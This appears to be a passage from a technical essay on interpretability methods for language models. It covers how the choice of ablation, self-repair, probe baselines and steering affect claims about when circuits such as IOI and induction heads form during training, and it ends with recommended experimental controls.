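Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 5, "John" has 6, and each of 50,000 other tokens has 0. An intervention that halves every logit improves the logit difference from −1.0 to −0.5 but lowers the probability of "Mary" from about 0.3% to 0.02%. Checking the two names separately would reveal this drop. Dahiya and Blondin guarded against this problem when selecting copying heads by also requiring the probability of the correct name to rise.

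### What goes in place of the ablated output

The effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe four common choices:

- Zero ablation removes everything the component contributes, including any part that is the same for every input.
- Mean ablation keeps what the averaged inputs have in common and removes what varies between them.
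- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input. It also keeps what the two inputs share, but it inserts information specific to the second one.
- Noise ablation uses the component's output from a run in which the experimenter has added random noise to the token embeddings.

Each ablation method tests a different claim. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because software translated a short program into its weights. At each position in a sequence, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but unnecessary under resampling, which preserves it. Similarly, zero ablation of an indirect object identification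 (IOI) circuit tests the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, whereas mean ablation mainly tests how the model chooses between names.

This is also why the same replacement can be harmless at an early checkpoint and disruptive later. Suppose a head never carries information about the names, but during training it comes to add the same vector on every input, and later layers adapt to receiving it. Zero ablation then has no effect early on but causes damage later, as if a mechanism had formed. Mean ablation has no effect at either checkpoint if the experimenter recomputes the average at each one. The later checkpoint's average would be an unfamiliar input for the early model.

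Mean ablation has weaknesses too. If a head outputs +3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the rest, mean ablation replaces its output with 0, a value the head never produces. How later layers respond to such a value may change during training. The mean also depends on which prompts are used to compute it, which is why Dahiya and Blondin computed their control mean only from prompts without a repeated name. Resampling avoids averages, but its results vary with the replacement chosen, so experimenters need to use many replacements.

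Miller and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by retesting the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The original study ablated heads outside the circuit by replacing their outputs with averages, and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

| Change in the test | Recovered logit difference |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
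| Resample instead of using averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Mention the repeated name first instead of second | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Arithmetic partly explains the last row. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.6 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.05 / 2.05, or 100%. Calculating each percentage first gives 90% and 500%, which average 295%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model had almost no preference on them. At an early checkpoint, the full model may have almost no preference on most prompts.

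Two other published circuits showed similar sensitivity, and no two of the seven earlier studies surveyed used the same method. A low score for an early checkpoint in one paper therefore can't be compared with a high score for a mature checkpoint in another. Using one method throughout a training run removes that difference, but the result may still depend on which method is used. A claim that the mechanism is absent is stronger if several replacement values support it.

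### When other components compensate

An ablation can also reduce a model's performance less than expected because later layers compensate for the change, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they calculated the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its outputs on other prompts and let the later layers recompute.

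When McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer, the top answer's logit fell, for most layers, by less than the layer's direct effect on it. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together offset about 70% of the reduction in the logit. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

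Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's whole contribution, so the model did better when a helpful head was ablated.

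The name suggests a backup system, but much simpler processes can have the same result. If one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later component reacts by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the reaction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Another source is the normalisation step just before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number, S′:

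change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head adds 0.2 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then raises the logit by 0.30 − 0.204, or about 0.1. Rushing and Nanda attribute very roughly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. They tested one head in the last layer of Pythia 160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Normalisation amplified what remained on 100% of those tokens with zero ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with resampling, which is another reason to avoid zero ablation.

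Normalisation can make an unchanged head look different at two checkpoints, because the formula, which also applies to logit differences, includes the intact model's score. Suppose a head adds 0.3 to the logit difference at both checkpoints and S/S′ is 1.1. Ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 0.33 if the intact model's logit difference is 0, but raises it by 0.07 if the intact model's logit difference is 4.

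A change in the amount of self-repair could imitate or conceal a change in the mechanism:

| Case | Head's direct effect, early → mature | Share repaired, early → mature | Loss from ablation, early → mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable head, fading repair | 1.0 → 1.0 | 70% → 0% | 0.3 → 1.0 |
| Growing head, growing repair | 0.3 → 1.0 | 0% → 70% | 0.3 → 0.3 |

In the first case, the ablation suggests that a mechanism is growing when it is not, and in the second it misses real growth.

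There is some evidence that layers react to each other differently as training proceeds. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, a layer often cancels part of what the previous layer wrote. In OLMo 7B, this cancellation was not consistently visible 5% of the way through training, but it had appeared by 21% and continued to strengthen. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer partly restored what was missing.

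Patrawala and colleagues caution that this restoration may come from a separate self-repair mechanism, so the cancellation they followed through training does not measure self-repair. But if self-repair also grows during training, it hides more of the mature effect than of the early one, which would make a weak effect at an early checkpoint better evidence of absence.

Calculating the head's direct effect at each checkpoint is a more direct check, because later layers cannot mask it. In Pythia 160M, the suppressing head's direct effect was almost zero when accuracy was lowest, so compensation doesn't explain why that head seemed inactive early on. The check is less useful for heads that act through other heads, such as previous-token heads. However, Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, so compensation may be less of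 a problem for the induction results.

### Information that is readable but may not be used

Because an ablation can miss a mechanism, researchers may instead look for the mechanism's information with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict a fact about the input from the model's internal states. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in those states, but training may not have put it there and the model may not use it.

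The probe for repeated names in *Detection Without Suppression* shows why the untrained baseline matters. The probe was 99% accurate during the IOI dip, but it was already about 89% accurate at random initialisation, so training added only about ten points. Even with random weights, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each position, and the probe can apparently learn to recognise a repetition from that mixture.

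A weak probe result can also reflect how often each answer occurs. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained a 30-million-parameter network to follow chains of relations to one of 40 answers. On questions in English-like sentences that the network could not yet answer, a probe predicted the answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for both chance and an untrained network. But a baseline that used only answer frequencies scored 4.8%, so most of the apparent signal could have come from unequal frequencies. A version with symbolic questions gave a clearer result, with the probe scoring 10.2% against 4.6% for both baselines.

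Lam-Muir could not follow this signal through training, because the sample included only questions that the network still got wrong. At each step between checkpoints, 8.9% of the questions left the sample because the network had learned them. Any trend could have reflected the changing questions, so Lam-Muir reports none. An ablation study has the same problem if it keeps only the prompts that each checkpoint answers correctly.

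The most extensive comparison between readable and used information across checkpoints is by Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*. It covers six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and four families of tasks. The experiment had three parts:

1. Train a probe to predict the target of the task from an internal state. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
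2. Add a vector of length one in the probe's direction to that state, and measure how far the right answer gains on its strongest rival. This is a form of steering.
3. Repeat the second step with random directions, and express the probe direction's effect in standard deviations of the random effects.

The probes scored at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 onwards. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, where the result was within two standard deviations of random directions. About two of 48 results would fall outside this range by chance alone. Four of the five that did were negative, all in the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was positive, in the largest model at step 8,000, and had disappeared by step 16,000.

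Xun concludes that information becomes readable long before it has a causal effect. The probe results support the claim that it becomes readable early, but there was no checkpoint before step 1,000, so they don't show how much a probe could have read from an untrained model. The steering results are much weaker evidence about when the models began to use the information. By the end of training, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers separated right from wrong with a score of 0.909, up from 0.524 at step 1,000. Relevant information was clearly reaching its output by then, yet steering still had no detectable effect. Because steering missed the causal use of information in the mature model, it can't establish that an early model did not use it.

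Xun also pushed only one internal state in one direction, and the direction that best separates examples for a probe may not be the one that later layers use. The relative size of the push also varied between checkpoints. In the largest model, the typical size of the state along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end, so a push of length one went from about 26 times the typical size to less than half of it. Xun reports that varying the strength of the push didn't help, but this doesn't address the choice of direction.

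This single-author study had two preregistered tests, and both were inconclusive. One examined whether the onset of control shifts with model size, and its confidence interval included zero. The other examined whether control develops consistently over training, and three of the six models gave no clear result. The lag Xun emphasises is therefore better read as a description of the data than as a hypothesis confirmed by a preregistered test.

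### Controls for the next experiment

Most of these problems have practical remedies:

- Experimenters can ablate random components at every checkpoint, matched to the candidate by layer and size of output. Xu's comparisons for induction heads show why one random set is not enough. The control has to cover the early checkpoints too, because a network's sensitivity to damage changes during training. An effect of 0.05 means little if random heads also produce 0.05, but it is informative if they produce 0.001.
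- Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the result comes from the architecture and the inputs. Probes need this baseline most, but it is also useful for transplants and isolation tests.
- Repeating the experiment with several random seeds shows whether an early null result recurs. The same job may fall to different heads in each run, so the experimenter has to identify the candidate mechanism separately each time.
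- Saving many checkpoints around the jump prevents a null result from long before it from standing in for one just before it. Xun's eight checkpoints were too far apart to show whether the one positive steering result was a brief real effect or noise.
- Experimenters should select components on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. Suppose that none of a model's 144 heads has any effect, but each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. The largest of the 144 measured effects will still be about 0.26 on average, which could easily pass for a weak early mechanism. On new prompts, the expected effect of the selected head is zero.
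- Researchers should verify that their checkpoint files really are different. Xun compared hashes, short fingerprints computed from the contents of each file, and found that a widely copied version of Pythia 2.8B had identical parameters under different step numbers. A separate public report described its files as identical from step 0 to step 6,300. Anyone who used them to look for an early transition would have been comparing an untrained model with itself.
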